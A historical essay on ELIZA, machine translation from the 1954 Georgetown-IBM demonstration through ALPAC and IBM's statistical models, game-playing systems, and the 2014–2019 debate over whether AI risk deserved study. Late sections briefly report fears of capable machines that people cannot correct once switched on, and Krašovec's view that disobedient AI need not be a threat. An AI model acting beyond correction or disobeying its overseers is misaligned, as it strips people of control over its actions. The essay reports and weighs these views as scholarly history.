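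Weizenbaum could have settled some of this by experiment, and Shrager thinks he built ELIZA to do so. On this account, Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine tells them, not as a chatbot, and DOCTOR was just the demonstration. The 1966 paper is good evidence for this. In it, Weizenbaum proposes making the program's replies gradually worse to see when people stop believing in them, and asks how much depends on what people hear about the program beforehand. An unpublished outline that he signed begins with people who think the other party understands them when it has grasped only a fragment.

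Shrager offers this as a hypothesis, though, and Weizenbaum later made the project sound more casual. In an interview that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum said he had taken all his tricks, "put them in a bundle, and started this ELIZA business".

Whatever Weizenbaum intended, he never ran the experiments. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study conversation, but they considered arguments about the computer's intelligence a distraction. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how such programs give people the feeling of a real conversation, but he never published that work.

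### "Several hundred patients an hour"

Kenneth Colby, the Stanford psychiatrist behind the program that Yershov tried, had worked with Weizenbaum for a while and thought such programs could treat people. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) presented the idea in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, one month after the ELIZA paper appeared. They wrote that "several hundred patients an hour could be handled by a computer system" (quoted by EMHIC Global). In their plan, human therapists would keep their jobs and help design and run the system.

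According to McCorduck, Colby argued that patients in state psychiatric hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, so even a poor artificial therapist would be better than what they had. Weizenbaum replied that people in distress should have a human being to listen to them. Colby agreed, but said that no one was available.

In 1967 Weizenbaum had objected only on technical grounds. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, that his work might conceivably lead to "some therapeutic developments", and that unsolved problems would delay Colby's plan for a very long time. McCorduck suspects that he "turned to moralizing" after failing to persuade people that Colby had copied his program. She is not neutral, since she sided with Colby and says that her own book made Weizenbaum her enemy. Even if he did hold a grudge, his objection could still be a good one.

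The weak point in Colby's argument is the assumption that a poor therapist is better than none. The published DOCTOR script gives a reason to doubt it. If a user typed "I want to kill myself", the script would match the sentence to its template for things people want, and the first reply listed would be "WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT TO KILL YOURSELF". Colby's program had its own rules, which he said contained real psychiatric skill, so it may have done better. But someone would have had to check how it handled such statements before connecting it to several hundred patients an hour.

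### *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Weizenbaum's worry extended well beyond therapy, and he had already raised it in the 1966 paper. He wrote that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever was responsible had to judge how far to believe it. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there".

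By 1972 Weizenbaum had written, in a passage that Berry reproduces, that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". If so, a person harmed by a decision has nobody to argue with and no basis for challenging it.

In the 1976 book, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, Weizenbaum developed this into a case against giving computers certain tasks at all. He argued that human thought cannot be reduced to logical operations, so a computer that calculates an answer has not exercised judgement. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, just as they could flip coins, and that some of their decisions might be correct. But he wrote that they "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also feared that people who got used to computers would come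 to see themselves as machines, and quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on officials who "did not judge; they calculated".

Weizenbaum denied that computers understand anything, but he did not need to claim that they would perform badly, and he didn't think they were unimportant. He was cautious because he had a low view of the machine's mind. He warned people not to rely on computers for certain decisions, but his warning gave them no reason to prepare for computers that might one day outdo them.

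One can object that people rely on thermometers, which understand nothing. If a computer made better diagnoses than doctors, refusing to use it would lead to deaths that a doctor's understanding of the patients would not make up for. Weizenbaum's argument is stronger for courts than for diagnosis, since a defendant is owed reasons and a hearing as well as the right verdict. His point about responsibility is also stronger than his point about understanding. If machines came to understand people, the point about understanding would weaken, but someone would still have to answer for what the machines decided.

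### McDermott and the program called UNDERSTAND

In the same year, the computer scientist Drew McDermott accused AI researchers of fooling themselves. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he attacked "wishful mnemonics", names that credit part of a program with the mental ability its programmer hopes it has. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 instead and see if he could convince anyone that it performs some part of understanding.

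One of McDermott's examples, preserved on C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* page, is a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. By 1976 people knew it as GPS, which McDermott called "a colorless term denoting a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles". But the letters had stood for "General Problem Solver", a name that McDermott said had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends the complaint to the names of AI tests. If a program beats people on a test called "reading comprehension", for example, headlines may claim that computers read better than humans.

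Weizenbaum's script has the same fault. It is called DOCTOR, and its store of replies prepared for later is called MEMORY. If he had given the script a meaningless name such as G0035, fewer people might have thought of using it to treat patients.

McDermott wrote that most AI workers were "responsible people who are aware of the pitfalls", and he was not trying to close the field down. His advice also leaves open the possibility that programs can understand. A loop called G0034 might understand a great deal, but its programmer would have to demonstrate it.

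### Did explaining ELIZA help?

Weizenbaum in effect predicted in the opening of his 1966 paper that people who learn how a program works will stop being impressed by it. The later stories about Yershov and the secretary are poor evidence that he was wrong, or that explanation fails to correct *overreliance* (acting on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants). Both knew they were typing to a machine, but nobody recorded whether they knew about the templates, and nobody compared people who had seen an explanation with people who hadn't.

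Confiding in a program also differs from relying on it. ELIZA gave no advice and stated hardly any facts, so users had very little to act on. The stories describe people telling it private things, which could be harmful if someone else read the conversations, but none describes anyone making a bad decision because of what ELIZA said.

Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, is the one person who definitely read the explanation and left a record of his reaction. After reading the 1966 paper he thought, "I bet I could write something to do that", almost exactly as Weizenbaum had predicted an observer would. Yet he did not dismiss ELIZA as a curio. According to Shrager, Cosell wrote his own version, his colleagues all played with it, and it spread through the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, until most researchers knew ELIZA only from his copy. Colby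 also knew how such programs worked, and he wanted to use them because there were too few therapists. Explaining a program may correct a false belief about it without making people less keen to use it.

Weizenbaum's other remedy was to change the program. He noticed that DOCTOR's replies got worse very quickly when users stopped playing the patient, so anyone who looked could easily find the weaknesses it was designed to hide. In 1966 he wrote that a useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings, and the new ELIZA of 1967 did some of this. When a user asked for the area of a ball, it checked whether to treat the ball as a circle and, when told no, as a sphere. When it could not interpret a sentence, it printed "I DIDN'T UNDERSTAND YOU". Weizenbaum did not report whether this made anyone trust the program less.

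## Machine translation and games: "just statistics" and "just brute force", 1954–2016

On 7 January 1954, ten years before Weizenbaum began work on ELIZA, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York, and it printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page.

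IBM had built the program with linguists at Georgetown University. It had a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings, six rules, and a little over 60 sentences that its makers had picked in advance (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, plus code numbers that determined which one the program chose and whether it swapped the word order. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "angle" or "coal". The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

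The program did translate, but only within very narrow limits. It did not distinguish nouns from verbs, and none of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a second clause. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, so the linguists could have added more like them. They had written codes specifically for each of the twenty or so other sentences, which the journalists liked best. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, still forecast that machines might be translating several languages in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years".

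Hutchins thinks Dostert's main aim was probably to attract money. The demonstration did so indirectly. Soviet scientists read about it and started their own project, and Soviet interest then seems to have prompted a large American grant in 1956, from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) through the National Science Foundation. Within months the Georgetown researchers had abandoned the 1954 coding scheme. Rival groups had been scornful from the start, so the demonstration misled sponsors and newspaper readers more than it misled specialists.

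### What ALPAC measured

By 1964 the sponsors were losing patience. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translation or editing. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific writing by this definition, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

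The report printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. In one, guinea pigs became "the maritime piglets". In another, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". A third system printed alternative meanings when it couldn't resolve an ambiguity, so the seeds in the experiment included "onion/bow".

ALPAC also had better evidence than funny examples. The psychologist John Carroll asked 36 people, half of whom knew no Russian, to rate sentences from three human and three machine translations of the same book. The scale ran from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text), and a 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Among the raters without Russian, the human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72, though a few machine-translated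 sentences scored higher than a few human ones.

Raw machine output was cheap, so ALPAC worked out whether it saved money once readers' time was included:

saving = *H* − *M* − (*N* × *W* × *T*)

ALPAC compared the costs of human and machine translation, including pay for the extra time readers needed with the machine version. For 1,000 Russian words, it put human translation at $21.60 and machine translation at $7.63. It estimated that each reader, paid $10 an hour, needed an extra 0.08 hours, which added 80 cents per reader. Machine translation therefore saved $13.17 with one reader but cost more overall with 18 or more. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations. If each copy had one reader, using machine translation would have lost the agency about $126 per 1,000 words.

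This is less decisive than it looks. The value of *T* came from Carroll's raters, who took twice as long over machine output. A second study in the same report found readers only 21 per cent slower, which would move the break-even point to more than 60 readers, although those readers also understood considerably less. The calculation for 175 copies also assumes that 175 people read each document to the end. If only ten do, machine translation still saves money. ALPAC itself suspected that some translations went unread, since it recommended research to prevent the production of translations "that are never read".

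### Right about 1966

People remember the ALPAC report for halting machine translation research. Hutchins (1996) writes that it ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the work was hopeless. For years afterwards, he says, an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful".

The report was less hostile than its reputation suggests. It first recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without demanding practical results. Hutchins omits this from his list of the final recommendations and includes only the second group, which concerned cheaper and faster translation. ALPAC favoured machines that helped human translators. At a West German military agency, for example, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small test, translators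 without the glossary needed 66 per cent more time on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

ALPAC also didn't start the decline. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had already been growing pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years, and Hutchins notes that the Georgetown project had received nothing after 1963. A few other projects carried on into the 1970s. The often repeated figure of $20 million wasted on machine translation is doubtful too. Hutchins thinks the true sum may have been $12–13 million, because the $20 million included other research and probably a lot of computer equipment. In an early draft, ALPAC, which then called itself the NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing, had put the sum at $15 million and refused to agree with a commentator who had called the field's pioneers "charlatans and crooks".

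ALPAC was right about the quality of machine translation in 1966. It was also more careful about the future than many of its readers. It called a sudden success "very unlikely" but said no one could rule it out, and it quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day but said no one knew when. The optimists made worse predictions. R. Ross Macdonald, the director of the Georgetown project, told Nelson that "freely usable" machine translation would arrive within four or five years, which is nearly what Dostert had said in 1954.

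ALPAC's real mistake was to underestimate demand. It looked at how much Russian the US government needed to read, found more translators than work, and saw no pressing need for machines. But at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited machine translations and were satisfied with them. The scientists didn't praise the grammar, and the translations were no cheaper than human ones, but they arrived much sooner. Half a century later, in 2016, Google said that its free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, mostly for people who would never have hired a translator.

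ALPAC had asked whether machine translation was worth buying, but people came to take its answer to mean that machine translation could not be done. Lin describes modern slogans being misread in the same way when people separate them from their original arguments. Hutchins thinks one of the four systems whose output ALPAC reprinted was a forerunner of SYSTRAN, a rule-based program that later sold well.

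### Translation by counting

IBM returned to translation in 1987 with a method it had developed for recognising speech. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that nobody in his group spoke French when they started to translate it, so four of them took a two-week course. The group relied mainly on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) had 30 million words of these proceedings.

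The method pretends that every French sentence *F* began as an English sentence in the speaker's mind and got garbled on the way out. The program looks for the English sentence *E* that makes this product as large as possible:

P(*F* | *E*) × P(*E*)

P(*E*) is the probability that someone would write *E* in English. IBM estimated it from how often each word follows the two words before it. Jelinek's group coined the term "language model" for this part, and the term survives in "large language model". P(*F* | *E*) is the probability of the French given the English, and it keeps the translation faithful to the original.

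To estimate that second part, the program has to learn which words translate which, without a dictionary. *IBM Models*, an online bibliography, credits the standard account to a 1993 paper by Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and two colleagues. Their simplest version, Model 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the program has seen only two pairs of phrases:

- la maison / the house
- la fleur / the flower

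The model starts with no information about either language, so it first gives "the", "house" and "flower" a probability of 1/3 each as translations of every French word.

In the first pair, "the" could come from "la" or "maison". Both are equally likely so far, so the program credits each with half a "the". It splits "house" in the same way, then does the same with the second pair. "La" now has one "the" (half from each pair), half a "house" and half a "flower", for a total of 2. The probability of "the" given "la" therefore rises to 0.5, while "house" and "flower" drop to 0.25. "Maison" has half a "the" and half a "house", so each gets 0.5.

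In the second round, the program splits the credit again using the new numbers. "House" is now twice as probable given "maison" (0.5) as given "la" (0.25), so "maison" gets two thirds of the credit for "house" and "la" gets one third. The credit for "the" still splits evenly. "La" therefore has credit for one "the", a third of a "house" and a third of a "flower", a total of 5/3, so the probability of "the" given "la" is now 1 divided by 5/3, or 0.6.

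| | "the" given "la" | "house" given "la" | "house" given "maison" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Round 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Round 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

With more rounds, the first and third columns approach 1 and the middle one approaches 0. (IBM's formula needs the probabilities in the other direction, French given English, but the procedure is the same.)

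It was accurate to call this "just counting", since the program only adds and divides. But it learned to match "maison" with "house" without being given the translation. ELIZA's rules are enough to show that it could never draw a conclusion from what a user typed, whereas the quality of Model 1's translations can't be predicted from its rules alone, because it depends on the millions of sentences the program counts. Those sentences also reflect the parliament's translators' understanding of French, which is partly why the program could translate without understanding the language itself.

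### "The crude force of computers is not science"

The group submitted its first results to COLING, a computational linguistics conference. Jelinek reproduces part of an anonymous review dated 1 March 1988. The reviewer wrote that Warren Weaver had recognised the statistical approach as early as 1949 and that it was "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The reviewer added, "The crude force of computers is not science ..."

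Way's *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* confirms the quotation, printing the same review from a copy that Brown kept on his office wall. Jelinek calls it a "rejection review", but the conference accepted the paper and published it in the proceedings as *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*. The reviewer's history was also questionable, because at least one researcher was still proposing statistical translation in print in 1956.

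Many researchers shared the reviewer's view. In the 2012 lecture *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, Ney quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1969 verdict that the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless" notion, and added that most experts in language processing and AI had agreed. Pierre Isabelle saw people shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief when Brown presented the work at another conference in 1988. Another researcher remembered colleagues laughing it off as a rehash of word-by-word translation, which he thought was probably fair at the time. Brown's manner may also have put people off. Isabelle remembered him announcing the end of rule-based translation, which Brown denies.

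In *Developments in MT Research in the US*, Wilks (1993) is a much better critic than the COLING reviewer because he looked at results. He had spent his career on the rival approach, giving computers explicit representations of meaning, and he conceded that IBM had done better than many sceptics thought possible. But in tests supervised by the US defence research agency, IBM's system did significantly worse than SYSTRAN on texts that were new to both, and its quality varied more. Statistics alone had produced acceptable translations of about 40 per cent of sentences. To improve on that, IBM had begun adding word endings, word senses and other linguistic information. Wilks compared the statistics to the stone in stone soup, which gets the credit for flavour that comes from the other ingredients.

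Wilks was right about 1993, but several of his reasons for expecting statistical methods to reach a limit have not held up. He wrote that "we cannot really imagine" answering questions or summarising by purely statistical methods. IBM's language model predicted each word from only the previous two, and he thought longer chains impractical. With chains 75,000 words long, he joked, generating whole novels would be trivial. He was correct that no one could store counts for chains that long, but neural language models later avoided this by learning from long passages without keeping a table of counts.

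By the late 1990s the statistical approach had won most of the prestige. Eugene Charniak, who had helped found computer science at Brown University, said on receiving a lifetime achievement award that he and many others had taken a "false track" by assuming that the mathematics of language was logic (Brown University, 2011). Proponents of the statistical approach then became dismissive themselves, although in its first papers IBM had asked linguists for help. Way complains that prominent statisticians told conferences that grammar wouldn't help and that linguists and translators had no role to play, even though all their systems learned from translators' work.

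### A clear sentence with the wrong meaning

In October 2017 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a mistranslated Facebook post. He had posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The police questioned him for several hours before realising the mistake and letting him go. According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Facebook apologised. The company had recently switched its translations from counting methods to neural networks, so the error was not a failure of IBM's method.

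This is plain overreliance, and a single Arabic speaker could have prevented it. The officers may have had no theory about the software, inflated or otherwise. People had known about the danger for decades. The West German agency that ALPAC admired warned its translators not to "accept blindly everything printed out by the machine", and gave examples of glossary entries that were wrong in context.

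Better translation had also made errors harder to spot. In the 1960s, Carroll measured how intelligible translations were and how faithful they were to the original. He pointed out that a translation could be clear and still wrong, but in his data the two scores rose and fell together almost perfectly, so garbled English was a useful warning. Police who saw "onion/bow" would have asked what it meant before arresting a man, but "attack them" is good Hebrew, so they had no reason from the wording to check it.

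### Chess, a quiz show and go

People made the same arguments about games, with "just search" in place of "just statistics". In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second, scoring them and working backwards much as Samuel's checkers program had. "Brute force" was a fair description of most of this, although chess experts had helped design the scoring. IBM itself denied on its website that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence.

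Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He changed his standard openly, and the program's narrowness gave him good reason to. A year later, McDermott, who had mocked his colleagues for naming a loop UNDERSTAND, argued in the same newspaper that saying Deep Blue doesn't think is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

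In February 2011 another IBM system, Watson, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The philosopher John Searle responded with a Wall Street Journal article called "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" He compared Watson to the man in his famous Chinese room thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules for handling the symbols. Searle argued that Watson therefore understood neither the questions nor its own answers, and didn't know it was playing a game. Wilks had similarly joked that IBM's translators worked in a "French Room".

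Searle was denying that Watson had a mind, and he congratulated IBM on its engineering. A user would need to know how often Watson would be right, and could not learn that from his argument. Watson's confidence score for each answer was more useful for this. When Watson answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities, it added a row of question marks and bet very little money, whereas the Facebook translation came with no warning that it might be wrong.

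Searle's point also didn't help predict where else Watson would work. IBM went on to sell it as an adviser on cancer treatment, though winning a quiz show was poor evidence that it could advise doctors. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations.

Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and had improved by playing against itself. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, collects what critics wrote afterwards. Before the match, people had said that Go needed something like artistic intuition. Later, James Bridle listed Go with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles", Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri stressed that its rules are fixed, and Kate Crawford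 called AlphaGo's play "statistical analysis at scale". Meredith Broussard wrote that AlphaGo was not intelligent because it had no consciousness.

Krašovec has a good reply to Crawford. He says she is right about the mechanism but doesn't explain why statistical analysis can't be intelligence. One could equally say that Lee's brain was just firing neurons, so her argument is another instance of the redescription fallacy. He replies to Broussard that a lack of consciousness doesn't imply a lack of intelligence. This is true by his definition of intelligence, roughly the ability to make effective decisions on one's own in response to an environment, but Broussard is evidently using a different one.

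His broader explanation is weaker. He thinks people cannot help connecting intelligence with awareness, so when they meet a machine that is clever but obviously not aware, they resolve the conflict by denying that it is clever. He offers no experiment to support this psychological claim. He also doesn't show that any of these five critics said before 2016 that go required real intelligence. Other people called it a game of intuition, so opinion about go may well have shifted without any critic changing their standard.

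Gray and Suri's conclusion, that "life is more complicated than a game of go", also deserves more credit than he gives it. AlphaGo could not hold a conversation or even play chess, and anyone who took its victory as proof that machines could now do most human work was wrong in 2016. Saying that nothing built from similar parts would ever be more general would have been a different and much riskier claim.

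### Did any of this affect safety?

The disputes over translation clearly affected research funding and prestige. The 1954 demonstration helped bring in grants, ALPAC helped stop them, and researchers could damage their reputations by taking statistics seriously in 1988, or grammar seriously a decade or so later. Evidence that the disputes changed how much attention anyone paid to safety is much harder to find. Hutchins, Jelinek and Wilks write about budgets, conference papers and the quality of translations, and hardly at all about harm. ALPAC worried that machine output was "sometimes misleading and sometimes wrong", but treated this mainly as a burden on readers.

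Dismissing machine translation could have had an indirect effect. Hutchins wrote in 1996 that many people still took its failure as an indisputable fact, and people who believe a technology has failed are unlikely to prepare for its success. They might otherwise have prepared for harms like the mistranslated greeting. But the police in 2017 had evidently not dismissed machine translation, since they acted on a translation it produced.

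Krašovec's article shows that someone can take AI's intelligence seriously without taking its dangers seriously. He wants critics to admit that AI is intelligent, but he sees demands that it be explainable or "aligned" with human aims as attempts to make it subservient. He quotes with approval another scholar's view that disobedient AI "is not necessarily a threat". Wiener had complained that people who thought machines unoriginal were dismissing the danger, but Krašovec thinks machines are very capable and still wants people to control them less.

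## The dispute over whether AI risk was worth studying, 2014–2019

In 1960 Wiener accused the public of ignoring the dangers of machines because it thought machines could do little, but he named nobody who reasoned this way. After 2014 several leading AI researchers openly reasoned this way. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom argued that such a machine could do almost unlimited harm and that people should start working on the problem long before anyone could build one.

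Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates soon voiced similar fears. The writer Ramez Naam pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that none of them was an AI researcher, and he quoted experts who were much less worried. Scott Alexander replied on his blog Slate Star Codex with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed prominent researchers who took the danger seriously. He doubted that the two camps disagreed as much as the opposing lists made it seem.

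In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a researcher remembers assuming that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about human extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several rounds of hype had come to nothing, so by 2012 most people in AI had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. This is one person's recollection, but disappointments like the one over machine translation could plausibly have had this effect.

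### Overpopulation on Mars

In an early 2015 interview, published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and face crowding and pollution there, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He repeated the comparison for years. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to other people starting a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

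Ng was making three arguments. He thought the danger was far off, perhaps by hundreds or thousands of years. He also thought present methods could not lead to it, since he saw no path from the software his field was writing to software that would "turn evil". And he thought early work would be useless, because he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 300 years is far off, but astronomers could usefully start tracking it now.

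The comparison also assumes that people will have plenty of warning. A Martian colony would fill up visibly over generations, so the settlers could respond as it grew. But Bostrom's readers worried about a machine that people might be unable to correct once they had switched it on.

### The Stanford report

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes a report every five years. The seventeen experts who wrote the first, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to do so soon, and that no "race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible".

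IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* treats that last remark as a claim that superintelligence is impossible. This is a little unfair, since the panel wrote "probably" and was contrasting real AI with films. The panel was also asked only to consider life in a typical North American city up to 2030, leaving out military uses. "Not imminent" was a reasonable judgement for 2016.

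Its picture of the technology has held up less well. The panel wrote that each application of AI typically needed years of specialised research and that advances would arrive gradually. It expected people to concentrate on tasks that machines did less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". The third AI100 report came out in November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the new panel found that AI was already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had thought beyond its reach. It also found that risks once seen as "pure science fiction" were now emerging.

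The 2016 panel underestimated some developments, but its predictions about transport look very optimistic. It predicted that self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace" and that traffic jams would become obsolete within fifteen years, of which four remain.

### Etzioni's poll

Also in September 2016, Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review headed "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". His evidence was a poll, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with long records of important work in the field. It contained Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) answered.

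| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He put 92.5 per cent of the answers in that category and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the leading AI textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI as evidence that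 experts weren't worried. They wrote that, with the same data, the headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close. He thought the experts in his own survey put too little weight on late dates. That survey, described in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, did ask about harm. By Dafoe and Russell's account, it went to the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. This evidence has its own weakness, because most of the people approached didn't reply, and those who were worried may have been keener to answer.

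Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll couldn't support its headline, but it did measure when the fellows expected superintelligence. None expected it within ten years, and by March 2026 nobody had built it.

Etzioni apologised only for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. His views were closer to his critics' than his headline suggested. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. The main disagreement was about whether a danger that distant deserved any work now.

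### Too far off, out of reach, too early to study

Waiting to prepare for a distant danger makes sense only if preparing is quick. If making superintelligence safe takes thirty years of research and the machine is forty years away, researchers can wait at most ten years to start. Nobody in 2016 knew either number. Dafoe and Russell compared the case with climate change, which people don't ignore just because its worst effects may be more than 25 years away. Etzioni's figures were also less comforting than he made them sound, because six of the eighty fellows expected superintelligence between 2026 and 2041. Treated as a rough probability, their share is 7.5 per cent, which is high for a possible catastrophe.

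The argument about methods had better evidence behind it. Ng pointed out that English–Chinese translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. In an answer reproduced in *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that nearly all the economic value of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) came from data that people had labelled, and that such data were scarce. Etzioni made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, far more material than a student has when preparing for an exam. At the time, no AI system could score above 60 per cent on a science test for thirteen-year-olds.

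All this showed that the methods of 2016 were not enough, but not how long people would take to find better ones. Ng himself wrote that his group was excited about learning from unlabelled data, and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. That uncertainty doesn't support an estimate of "hundreds of years". Dafoe and Russell gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called energy from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is hand-picked, and a skeptic could answer it with Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985.

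Ng and Etzioni also argued against claims their better opponents had not made. Ng doubted that AI was on a path to sentience, and Etzioni complained that the popular view "equates intelligence with autonomy". Both are fair replies to fears of film-style killer robots, but Dafoe and Russell were concerned about a very capable machine pursuing badly specified objectives. That requires no malice or consciousness, as Wiener's bottle factory example had already shown. Etzioni was right that a clever program need not act on its own, but developers can choose to build one that does.

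The remaining claim was that early work would be useless, which could be true even if superintelligence were dangerous and close. Many researchers found it persuasive. In a survey that Slate Star Codex discussed, 63 per cent thought working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, 28 per cent thought it equally valuable and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable.

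Some researchers worked on AI safety during the dispute, and their results are better evidence than opinion of whether it was worth studying. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and universities published a list of safety problems that people could study on existing systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things in its way. Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley the same year. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour was better. Developers later used the same basic method to turn language models into assistants.

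Work that began when most experts thought superintelligence was decades away was in wide use within about five years. It is much less clear whether it helped with Bostrom's problem. It made chatbots more attractive to customers as well as better behaved, and people can't reliably rate a machine's behaviour if they don't understand what it is doing. Still, although Ng had said "I don't know how to productively work on that", other researchers found ways to. By 2019 Russell had written a book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called "crystallized proof" that top scientists now took AI safety seriously.

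### The sceptics' best case

The record of past forecasts supported the sceptics. Simon's forecast for 1985 and Dostert's for machine translation had both been wrong, and anybody who had reorganised research around their dates would have wasted a lot of effort. AI was also already doing harm. The Stanford panel hoped that AI could make decisions about loans and jail less biased than when humans made them. But it noted that some speech recognition worked poorly for women and for people with accents, and warned that biased systems could deepen existing social biases. It wrote that society was "underinvesting" in research on such effects, and that American laws on hacking and copyright left researchers unsure whether they could legally take a company's AI system apart to test it.

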